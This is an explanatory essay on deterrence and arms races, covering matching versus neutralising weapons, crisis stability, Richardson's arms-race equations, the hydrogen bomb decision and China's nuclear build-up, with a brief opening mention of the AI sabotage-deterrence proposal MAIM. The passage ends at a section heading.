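# Matching or neutralising a rival's weapons: deterrence and arms races from nuclear missiles to AI

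## What does it mean to match a rival's weapon, and what to neutralise it?

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making an attack look like a bad idea. In an arms race, two rivals keep building weapons in response to what the other builds. Both depend on how a state responds when a rival gains a dangerous new weapon. It can build something comparable, or try to make the rival's weapon useless. Strategists developed most of the arguments about this choice during the Cold War, when the weapons were nuclear missiles. The choice has come up again with advanced AI, where the main rivals are the United States and China. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage.

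Suppose a rival deploys a hundred nuclear missiles that can reach a country's cities. The country can build missiles of its own, so that any attack would bring a ruinous reply. It can build interceptors to shoot the rival's missiles down, or buy weapons accurate enough to destroy the launchers before they fire. Or, if it notices the programme early enough, it can try to stop the missiles from being built, for instance by sabotaging or bombing the factories.

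Building missiles in reply is matching. The other options are ways of neutralising, which means making a rival's capability useless. A government can stop the rival from acquiring the weapon, destroy it on the ground in a disarming attack, or defend against it once it has been launched. It can also do several of these at once.

### Matching need not mean copying

A state matches a rival when it answers the rival's capability with an equivalent one, or with a different one that deters equally well. So a country facing a hundred land-based missiles needs forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, known as a second-strike capability, but not necessarily a hundred land-based missiles of its own. In the 1950s the US Navy, which was competing for money with bombers and land-based missiles, argued that a small number of missiles on submarines would deter as well as a much larger number on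 land, because an enemy could not easily destroy the submarines.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that this kind of answer is also cheap, because a state can protect the forces it would retaliate with for much less than a rival spends trying to become able to disarm it. He estimated that the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. One side's submarine missiles are also of little use for hunting the other side's submarines, so each side can decide how many it needs regardless of how many the other has.

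Not everyone accepted this. Jervis considered two objections. The first is that rivals and third countries treat raw numbers as a sign of resolve, so a state with fewer missiles loses bargaining power even if it is no less safe. The second is that a rival with more missiles could fight a slow nuclear war, wearing down the other's forces a few at a time while holding its cities hostage. If either is right, matching a rival again means something closer to copying its arsenal. Jervis replied that both objections depend on what leaders believe. Superiority helps in bargaining mainly when both sides treat it as real, and no one can start a limited nuclear war with any confidence unless the opponent seems willing to keep it limited. This is plausible, but it makes a state's safety depend partly on persuading its rival, and a defence ministry may well prefer to buy the extra missiles.

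### Punishment and denial

Matching a rival's weapon corresponds roughly to deterrence by punishment, and neutralising it to deterrence by denial. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) distinguished punishment, which prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return, from denial, which prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, described punishment as acting on a rival's intentions and denial as acting on its capabilities, either by blocking it from getting the means of attack or by defences that make those means ineffective.

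A government can defend a land border by threatening punishment or by denial. For punishment, it can station a small garrison as a tripwire, too weak to stop an invasion and there solely to trigger retaliation if attacked. For denial, it needs a force large enough to defeat the invasion. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) stresses that this only works if the force is in or near the likely place of attack and the enemy knows what it can do.

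Defences need not be perfect to deter. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review in *per Concordiam*, relays the point that they only have to convince a challenger that an attack will fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. A very determined challenger may attack anyway, so strategists often back denial with a threat of punishment. Defences against nuclear weapons must meet a far higher standard, because a single missile that gets through can destroy a city.

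It is hard to tell how well denial deters in practice. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly found that two case studies, one of Israel's missile and civil defences and one of Japan's missile defence against North Korea, did not show how the defences had shaped the enemy's decisions. Every form of deterrence raises the same problem, because when an attack never happens there is little evidence of why.

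### Striking first

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy enough of a rival's nuclear forces to weaken its retaliation. It requires counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the rival's weapons and command systems rather than at its cities.

How tempting a first strike looks depends heavily on how the weapons are built, including how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and two warheads aimed at a silo have a 90% chance of destroying the missile inside. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 can target 50 silos and destroy about 45 missiles. The attacker then has no missiles left and the victim has about 55. If each missile carries four warheads, 50 missiles carry 200 warheads, enough to target all 100 silos and destroy about 90 missiles. The attacker then has 50 missiles left and the victim has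 about ten. Each side starts with the same number of missiles as before, but whoever fires first now comes out far ahead, provided the victim doesn't launch before the warheads land. Jervis warned of this danger if both superpowers came to rely on land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

States can attack early for two different reasons. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Jervis describes the pressure to preempt in Europe in the summer of 1914, when both sides thought that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so too.

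A preventive attack is a strike that a state makes now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear bomb, which it did not yet have. Preventive attacks usually stem from a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Jervis notes that even leaders who make such a promise sincerely cannot bind their successors. Bismarck once called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government that regarded war as inevitable would be foolish enough to let its enemy pick the moment.

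A disarming attack can be preemptive or preventive. The same raid on missile launchers is preemptive if the crews are fuelling the missiles and preventive if the missiles will not be ready for three years.

### Two kinds of stability

Strategists judge weapons partly by their effect on stability, a term with unusually many meanings. In its narrow sense, it has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels compelled to build more because of what the other builds. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) attributes this two-part definition to Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START talks, and notes that it closely resembles a joint Soviet-American statement on future arms talks.

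The economist Thomas Schelling gave the first long account of crisis stability in 1960. He worried that two governments that both wanted peace could end up at war because each feared the other was about to strike. If one side considers striking out of this fear, the other side knows it and has more reason to strike.

In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales, because in both a state reacts to its own vulnerability. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes or hours. Within days it can raise their alert level, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Within months it can move existing weapons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have sent missiles to Cuba partly because he learned in early 1962 that the Americans had examined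 a first-strike plan the previous summer. Over years a state can build a bigger arsenal.

Acton is probably right about the common cause, but a weapon can still help one kind of stability and harm the other. Missiles on trucks, for example, are hard to find and so hard to destroy. A state that adds a hundred of them gives its rival much less reason to strike first in a crisis, but those missiles can also hit the rival. The rival may think, rightly or wrongly, that the state is preparing to attack, and build a hundred more missiles of its own. Acton himself observes that build-ups intended to make a state's weapons more survivable can set off this reaction.

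Critics have long complained that all this mistakes the weapons for the cause of war. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1988 that misreading each other's intention to attack is not the main reason states attack. Acton grants that politics drives conflict. He claims only that once relations are bad enough for nuclear use to be thinkable, it would be much better if no one felt pushed into it by fear that the other side would strike first. That claim seems modest, and the critics don't really refute it.

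### The security dilemma

A state that only wants to be left alone can still cause its rival to arm, because the measures one state takes for its safety often make others less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma, and most strategists start from Jervis's account of it. It is rare within a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain, however, needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whether or not Britain meant to.

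Jervis argued that the dilemma is much worse in some conditions than in others, and that two things decide how bad it gets.

One question is whether offence or defence has the advantage. In peacetime, this depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. For missile defence, analysts use the cost-exchange ratio, which is what an attacker pays to get one more warhead through, divided by what the defender pays to stop it. When defence is cheaper than attack, arms races tend to die out. If one side adds 100 units of arms, the other might need only 50 to feel as safe as before. The first side then adds 25, and if the replies keep halving, the total never passes 200. If each reply has to be 50% larger than the move that provoked it, the build-up grows until one side runs out of money.

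In a crisis, the offence-defence balance determines whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the facts. Europe's armies went to war in 1914 convinced that attacking would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns heavily favoured the defender. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into the enemy's territory. The navies did know that submarines, mines and coastal forts made attacking a fleet in harbour hopeless, so each navy prepared to defend itself.

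It also matters whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons and its neighbours can see that it has, while an aggressor reveals its intentions by buying offensive ones. Diplomats argued about this at length between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some weapons clearly belonged in one category or the other, even if there was no sharp line between them. Simon had a point. A fort cannot be used to invade another country, and most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

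Putting the two together gives four situations, which Jervis illustrated with cases both historical and nuclear.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The worst case. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and peaceful states can often all be fairly safe. Most of history looks like this. |
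| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay. A nuclear example would be missile submarines facing very good submarine-hunters. | The safest case. A nuclear example would be missile submarines that no one can find, with neither side believing in limited nuclear war. |

### The trouble with shields

A great many strategists have welcomed building missiles to match a rival's and feared building interceptors to stop them, even though the interceptor is, by ordinary standards, the most innocent of the weapons they could choose. It does nothing until someone else fires, and its purpose is to save cities. Building missiles in reply means preparing to kill millions of people.

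Jervis describes this reversal: "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." When neither side can protect its people, both must show restraint. A state that could protect its people would be free to threaten or attack others, and even an imperfect defence might stop the few missiles its rival had left after a first strike. This is why some arms controllers of the 1970s opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile silos, where they would protect the means of retaliation. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes how the idea that missile defence undermines mutual deterrence spread from Schelling and his colleagues into American policy, and arguably supplied the reasoning for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. But the essay questions whether mutual vulnerability suited the United States, which wanted to protect distant allies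 such as West Berlin as well as itself. That is harder for a state that has accepted that its own cities are vulnerable.

Defences aroused suspicion before missiles existed. By Churchill's account, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would feel very differently about their foreign policies once Germany had finished its western fortifications and they realised that France could not get in. The forts could not move, yet he expected them to change how other countries behaved. A government that doesn't plan to use its shield this way will find it hard to believe that its rival sees the same threat in it, and has no easy way to prove the rival wrong.

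## Do rivals' arms build-ups drive each other?

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, developed a mathematical forerunner of Jervis's account of replies that shrink or grow. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published them in 1919, but few people noticed until 1960, seven years after his death.

### Richardson's equations

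Let x and y be the levels of arms of two countries. Richardson gave one equation for how fast each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, ky is the country's reaction to its rival's arms. The larger k is, the more the country builds for each unit the rival has. Richardson called the term −ax fatigue, because arms are expensive and the more a country has, the harder it is to keep adding to them. The last term, g, is grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make the country arm even if its rival had nothing. If the country is content, g is negative. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

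The arms race settles if ab is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. The first country's arms then level off at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), according to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University.

If a = b = 0.5, g = h = 10 and each side reacts mildly, with k = l = 0.3, both countries settle at 50. At that level, each adds 15 a year in response to its rival and 10 out of grievance, and cuts 25 because of fatigue. If something pushed both up to 100, they would drift back to 50.

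If the reaction doubles, so that k = l = 0.6, each country adds 30 a year because of its rival and 10 out of grievance when both are at 50, but loses only 25. The net gain is 15 a year. At 100, it is 20 a year. Two countries that start with nothing have about 170 each after ten years and about 640 after twenty.

Two countries can arm without limit even if neither has a grievance. If k and l stay at 0.6 but both countries are content, with g = h = −10, the outcome depends on where they start. Both disarm if each starts with 90 units, but both arm without limit if each starts with 110. This is another example of the security dilemma. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

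Richardson did not think governments had to behave this way. He said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think."

### Four points on a graph

Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances reacted equally strongly and tired equally fast. If so, a graph of the yearly increase against the total should be a straight line.

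The growth in spending rose with total spending in very nearly a straight line. Spending grew by £5.6 million when the total averaged £202 million, by £10.1 million at £210 million, by £23.8 million at £227 million and by £50.3 million at £264 million. The slope of the line implied that reaction exceeded fatigue, so the race was unstable. The line also implied that spending would not grow if the total were about £195 million. Richardson concluded that slightly smaller budgets might have prevented the arms race and perhaps the war, which few historians would accept.

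There are only four data points, and the total hides who was reacting to whom. French spending rose from £48.6 million to £57.1 million between 1909 and 1911, while German spending fell slightly, from £63.1 million to £62.5 million. German spending then jumped to £95.4 million in 1913. That could be a delayed reaction, but the combined figures can't show it. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that runaway growth could equally come from pressures inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third country.

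Later researchers have mostly failed to find stable equations of this kind in military spending. India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 looked like the best example, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The results also depend on how researchers measure spending and which other variables they include.

Even so, some governments have declared a policy of reacting to their rivals. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Brose (2014) argues in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* that German fear of Russian armaments and British fear of the German navy contributed heavily to the war. So the idea that rivals' build-ups drive each other is hard to dismiss, but that doesn't mean k is a fixed number anyone can measure.

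### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States often reacted to Soviet weapons that did not exist, so the Cold War fits Richardson's model less well than it first seems to. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, and some forecasts went as high as 800, but the Soviet Union kept fewer than 200.

Fears of a missile gap followed the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Some American forecasters predicted that the Soviets would have as many as 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the early 1960s. In September 1961, intelligence analysts using satellite photographs estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs anyway.

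In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), a speech in San Francisco, US defence secretary Robert McNamara conceded that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He thought the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a response to the American one. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" and used it to argue against a heavy missile defence. In *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), released by the U.S. Department of Defense, he predicted that the Soviets would respond to such a defence by expanding their offensive forces enough to cancel it out.

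The American stockpile peaked that same year, at 31,255 warheads. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for nearly two decades while the American total fell, and peaked in 1986 at roughly 40,000, by the usual outside estimates. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviets built whether the Americans were building or cutting.

This fits poorly with a simple version of action and reaction, but perhaps less poorly than it seems. In Richardson's model a country reacts to the level of its rival's arms, and a rival with more than 20,000 warheads still gives it plenty of reason to build. Totals also don't measure quality. While the United States was retiring older weapons, it was making its missiles more accurate and putting several warheads on each, partly to counter missile defences.

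### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked on the vulnerability of American bombers, thought it was a myth that American planners always assume the worst about Soviet plans and build to meet it, forcing the Soviets to respond. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested whether the planners did assume the worst. He compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber deployments, which defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviets actually deployed.

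The secretaries had usually guessed too low. In 49 of the 51 cases the Soviets ended up with more than the midpoint of the predicted range, and in 42 they exceeded the top. The real increases averaged at least double the expected ones. Wohlstetter acknowledged the missile gap but pointed out that the United States had overestimated only ICBMs, and that in the same years it had underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by about as much.

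He also found that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since its plateau of 1956–61, whereas a runaway arms race should have made it rise.

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, also argued that expecting a large enemy force can discourage a reply as easily as provoke one. McNamara rejected a heavy defence of American cities because he expected the Soviets to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences because it underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make them obsolete. Governments have other things to buy, so at some point they stop adding weapons. A 1958 study imagined the West needing half a million missiles to keep up in a race to destroy the other side's missiles. Wohlstetter noted that these would have cost more than the entire US national product.

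The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes Wohlstetter's paper as an attempt to undermine the 1972 arms agreements and the policy of better relations with Moscow. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, defended the action-reaction view in 1975. He compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill and argued that the United States should step off first and see whether the Soviets followed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which supports modernising American nuclear forces, still complains that critics of new weapons rely on the action-reaction story and that few people know the history well enough to contest it.

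Regardless of the motive, the evidence is weaker than "49 out of 51" suggests. The predictions overlapped, so a single Soviet build-up could prove many of them wrong. They also began just after the missile gap had closed, when the secretaries had good reason to stop guessing high. The estimates were soon too high again. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites an intelligence projection of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but the Soviet Union reached fewer than half that. Podvig also writes on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do in the 1970s.

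Low forecasts don't show that the Soviets were ignoring the Americans. The secretaries may have guessed low partly because they did not expect the Soviet Union to try so hard to catch up. Wohlstetter refuted the claim that the United States *always* exaggerates and *always* overreacts, but not the looser claim that each side's forces influenced the other's.

### Armies, navies and congressmen

Other critics think the rival is mostly an excuse, and that weapons are built because the armed services compete for money, companies want contracts and politicians want votes. Congressman Les Aspin said in 1974 that the Pentagon was never really competing with the Soviet Union: "it's the Army vs. the Navy."

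In his speech on action and reaction, for example, McNamara attacked the arms race at length and then announced a limited missile defence, ostensibly against China. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls the speech "deeply conflicted" and refers readers to a study of the domestic politics behind it. The U.S. State Department's official history describes McNamara advising President Johnson against deployment even though Congress might "crucify" him for it. By some accounts, McNamara had settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because he doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

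Wohlstetter was not persuaded by the bureaucratic explanation either. Bureaucracies shape what a country buys, but many compete for the same money and some exist to cut spending. He thought bureaucracy should, if anything, make a state slow to respond.

Both explanations can be true. The Soviet Union was deploying its own missile defence in 1967, which gave Congress cause for alarm, and domestic politics then shaped what the United States built. States do react to their rivals' build-ups, but erratically. A state may leave a rival's restraint unanswered for years because no one in its capital gains from noticing it.

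### Do arms races lead to war?

Even if rivals do drive each other's build-ups, those build-ups may not end in war. Richardson's equations do not model the decision to fight. He noted that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some.

Michael Wallace published the first influential statistical test of the link between arms races and war in 1979, using 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, but in only three of the other 71.

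Later research did not find such a large difference. Wallace had split large wars into many pairs of countries, so the First World War counted several times, and other researchers could not reproduce his measure of an arms race. Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983 with major-power disputes up to 1970, merging the pairs and using a simpler measure of mutual build-up. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and ten of the thirteen wars did not follow one.

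Later work again supported part of Wallace's result. Susan Sample, who also studied disputes since 1816, found that mutual build-ups made escalation to war more likely, although nuclear weapons seemed to weaken the effect. Studies of disputes leave out any arms race that never led to one, so in 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison started instead from a list of rival states between 1816 and 1993. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

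Two states that hate each other and expect to fight will buy weapons and will also fight more often, so this evidence doesn't show that the arms caused the wars. Studying only rivals helps, but some rivalries are much more bitter than others, and a rivalry may be at its worst when both sides are arming. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued in 2011 that researchers have to treat arms races as part of a rivalry rather than as a separate cause. There are also very few nuclear rivalries to study, and none has yet produced a nuclear war. I think the evidence supports only the conclusion that an arms race is a warning sign and probably sometimes a cause.

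### When building up makes sense

A correlation between arms races and war wouldn't prove that a state was wrong to arm. Charles Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) compares building up with holding back. A state arms rationally if building is its best option given its resources, the balance between offence and defence, and what it can know about its rival's motives. War may still follow, but it would be the result of the dangerous situation the state faced, since restraint would have been riskier. An arms race does harm when a state builds even though restraint would have left it safer.

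A state whose rival knows where its 20 missiles are has good reason to build more, or to hide the ones it has, even if the rival then builds more too. A state with hundreds of warheads on submarines that no one can find has much less to gain from building more. If it buys accurate missiles that threaten the rival's forces, the rival may become more nervous and expand those forces.

By this test, American planners in 1960 had a reasonable case for building up, because they could not see what the Soviets had and guessing too low might have been disastrous. After September 1961, the case for continuing on the same scale was much weaker. But the test is hard to apply at the time, since it depends on what the rival would do if the state held back.

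### China's build-up

China offers a current test. It kept a small arsenal for decades, and in 2020 the Pentagon still estimated its warheads in the low 200s. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists now estimate about 620. China has also built about 350 new missile silos, 320 of them in three fields in its northern deserts.

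The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that Russia has perhaps 4,400, in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They think China already has more ICBM launchers than either country, but expect its warhead stockpile to remain much smaller.

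How many warheads China will build is uncertain. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon used to project about 1,500 by 2035 but has left that figure out of its last three reports. Kristensen and colleagues say the projections seem to extend the growth of 2019–23 in a straight line, and growth has since slowed, with SIPRI's estimate rising by only about 20 warheads during 2025. China would probably need to produce new plutonium to build far more than 1,000 warheads.

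American forecasts about China have a poor record too. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. Even the current estimate depends on assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of these silos, but commercial satellite images have not shown widespread loading.

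One explanation for the build-up is that China fears a first strike. The new silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and Chinese missile crews rehearse surviving an attack and firing back. China is also building early-warning satellites so that it could launch before incoming warheads land. These steps are consistent with protecting a second-strike capability, which may be rational by Glaser's test. But Kristensen and colleagues also point out that China's mobile launchers, hidden in tunnels across large mountain areas, already make it impossible to destroy every missile. That makes it harder to explain why China needs so many more missiles, unless its leaders doubt that the few surviving ones would get past American missile defences.

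A different explanation is political. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, believes Beijing thought its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. On this account, China wants to make the United States less confident of American dominance overall, and the number of warheads matters as a symbol of strength. Several American officials go further, saying China wants parity with the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the current expansion will lead to parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.

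Domestic explanations are harder to check. Zhao notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know their own government's nuclear strategy, and corruption in the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, was bad enough that some silo lids reportedly did not work. This could mean that a service with a lot of money and little scrutiny built more than the strategy required, or just that a few people around Xi Jinping made the decision and others carried it out badly.

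A simple action-reaction model explains China's build-up poorly, because the American stockpile stayed roughly level while China's nearly tripled. And in the 1980s, when the United States had more than 20,000 warheads, China built very few. In Richardson's terms, either China's reaction grew stronger or its fatigue fell. Both seem likely, because China is far richer than it was, relations with Washington are worse, and American conventional weapons and missile defences have improved. The survivability and political explanations probably each account for part of the build-up.

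The United States may now react in turn. It has long planned its forces around Russia, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals expired in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda note that a planned sea-launched cruise missile could cause the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996, depending on which warhead it carries.

Smith also observes that three countries can arm without limit even if any two of them would settle on their own. In the mild case above, two countries with k = l = 0.3 settle at 50. If an identical third country joins and each reacts to both of the others, their arms grow without limit. The United States would be in something like this position if it tried to match Russia and China combined, but it could instead decide that its submarines already deter both.

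## When does matching a rival keep the peace?

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, sooner than most Americans had expected. Some scientists and officials wanted to answer with a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and because designers could keep adding deuterium, there was no obvious limit to the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union might be working on one too, so the United States had to decide whether it needed its own hydrogen bomb to deter a Soviet one.

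### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build the Super. All eight who met, under Robert Oppenheimer, opposed it, although their report put the chance of success within five years at better than even (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon, mainly because they thought its only use would be to slaughter civilians. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and expected to be able to detect any test that broke it.

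They argued on military grounds that the United States did not need the weapon even if the Soviets got it. If the Soviets used a Super, reprisals with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but would devastate only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy. Several atomic bombs spread across a country could therefore cause as much destruction as one Super, and very few Soviet cities were so large that destroying them would take a Super. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told Truman that building Supers might not let the United States destroy a much larger area by 1956 than making more atomic bombs would.

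Three of the five commissioners opposed the Super, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to build it if secret talks with Moscow failed. Dean feared that a Soviet monopoly would shake the confidence of America's Western European allies. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". He also thought the Kremlin would not believe a promise to abstain, and that reversing the decision later, during a tense period, might look like a sign of hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for only the Soviets to have the weapon, and said American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it.

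Truman (1950) sided with them in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announcing that work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

The Joint Chiefs were probably right about the Soviets. Within weeks the Soviet government ordered its designers to build a one-megaton weapon, as the Russian weapons physicist Goncharov recounted. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Soviet leaders needed no persuading to build the bomb.

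Holding back from building a hydrogen bomb would not necessarily have put the United States in danger. The Americans tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some hydrogen fuel but was probably smaller than the largest American atomic bomb, and the Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb, or Super, until November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York considered what would have happened if the United States had held back until the 1953 Soviet test alarmed it. He estimated that it would then have tested a Super between September 1955 and April 1956, about when the Soviets did. He thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the 1952 American test, which had shown them that a better design existed.

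York wrote with hindsight, while Truman could not know how far the Soviets had got. York also leaves Dean's worry about the allies mostly unanswered. But his account supports the committee's claim that the United States could have deterred a Soviet hydrogen bomb without building one of its own. That claim depends on American bombs surviving a Soviet attack, which the committee could more or less assume in 1949.

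### The force that survives

By the late 1950s, no one could assume that matching a rival's weapons would keep the peace. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on being able to strike back with the forces left after an attack, which he called the ability to strike second. Most people, he argued, were comparing the forces each side had before an attack.

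The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a country with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would almost certainly never arrive. He put each bomber's chance of surviving an attack at about one in a million, even if the ten stood at ten different bases in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside a bomb's crater.

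A retaliatory force must also do more than survive. It must be safe and affordable to run in peacetime. After an attack, it must survive, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets even if people are in shelters. If four-fifths of the remaining force gets past each of these five wartime obstacles, only about a third of the original force destroys its targets. Different weapons fail at different points. Submarines, for example, are good at surviving but may be hard to reach with an order.

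Wohlstetter's best example of bad matching was the American response to the first Soviet long-range missiles. The United States arranged to put shorter-range Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, which reassured frightened allies. But the missiles were close to the Soviet Union, so their crews would get little warning of an attack. The missiles also ran on liquid oxygen, so crews could not keep them fuelled for long. Missiles like these threaten an enemy but are nearly useless once it has attacked, so they give it a reason to attack first.

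He also doubted that a surprise attack would always be insane. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders believed that they were about to lose Eastern Europe, or that the Americans were about to strike, attacking might seem less risky than waiting.

Wohlstetter was too pessimistic about the early 1960s, because the Soviets turned out to have very few long-range missiles. But his distinction doesn't depend on that forecast, and most later strategists adopted it. They disagreed about how large the arsenal should be, since a planner who expects to lose most of a force can always ask for a bigger one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a response to Wohlstetter, accepted that what counts is what would survive an attack, and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal".

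### How much is enough?

McNamara tried to set a limit with a standard he called assured destruction, which required the United States to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union even after a surprise attack. In 1965 he defined unacceptable damage as killing between a quarter and a third of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of its industry. By 1968 he had lowered the threshold to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of the industry.

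Robert McNamara had no way of knowing what would deter Soviet leaders. He based his numbers largely on the point at which extra warheads would add little damage. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for him, published the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

| One-megaton warheads that reach the Soviet Union | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
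| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Going from 400 warheads to 800 adds almost nothing to the industrial damage, because the first 400 have already destroyed the big targets. So a state that is sure it can deliver 400 has little reason to care whether its rival has 1,000 or 5,000, unless the rival could use the extra warheads to destroy the 400.

President Nixon adopted a similar idea, called sufficiency, in 1969. His administration's criteria included a reliable second-strike force, but they also required that the Soviets not be able to do significantly more damage to the United States than they would suffer themselves. That requirement meant comparing the two arsenals again. Meanwhile, American war plans continued to aim much of the arsenal at Soviet forces, despite what McNamara had said about cities and factories.

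### Warheads against silos

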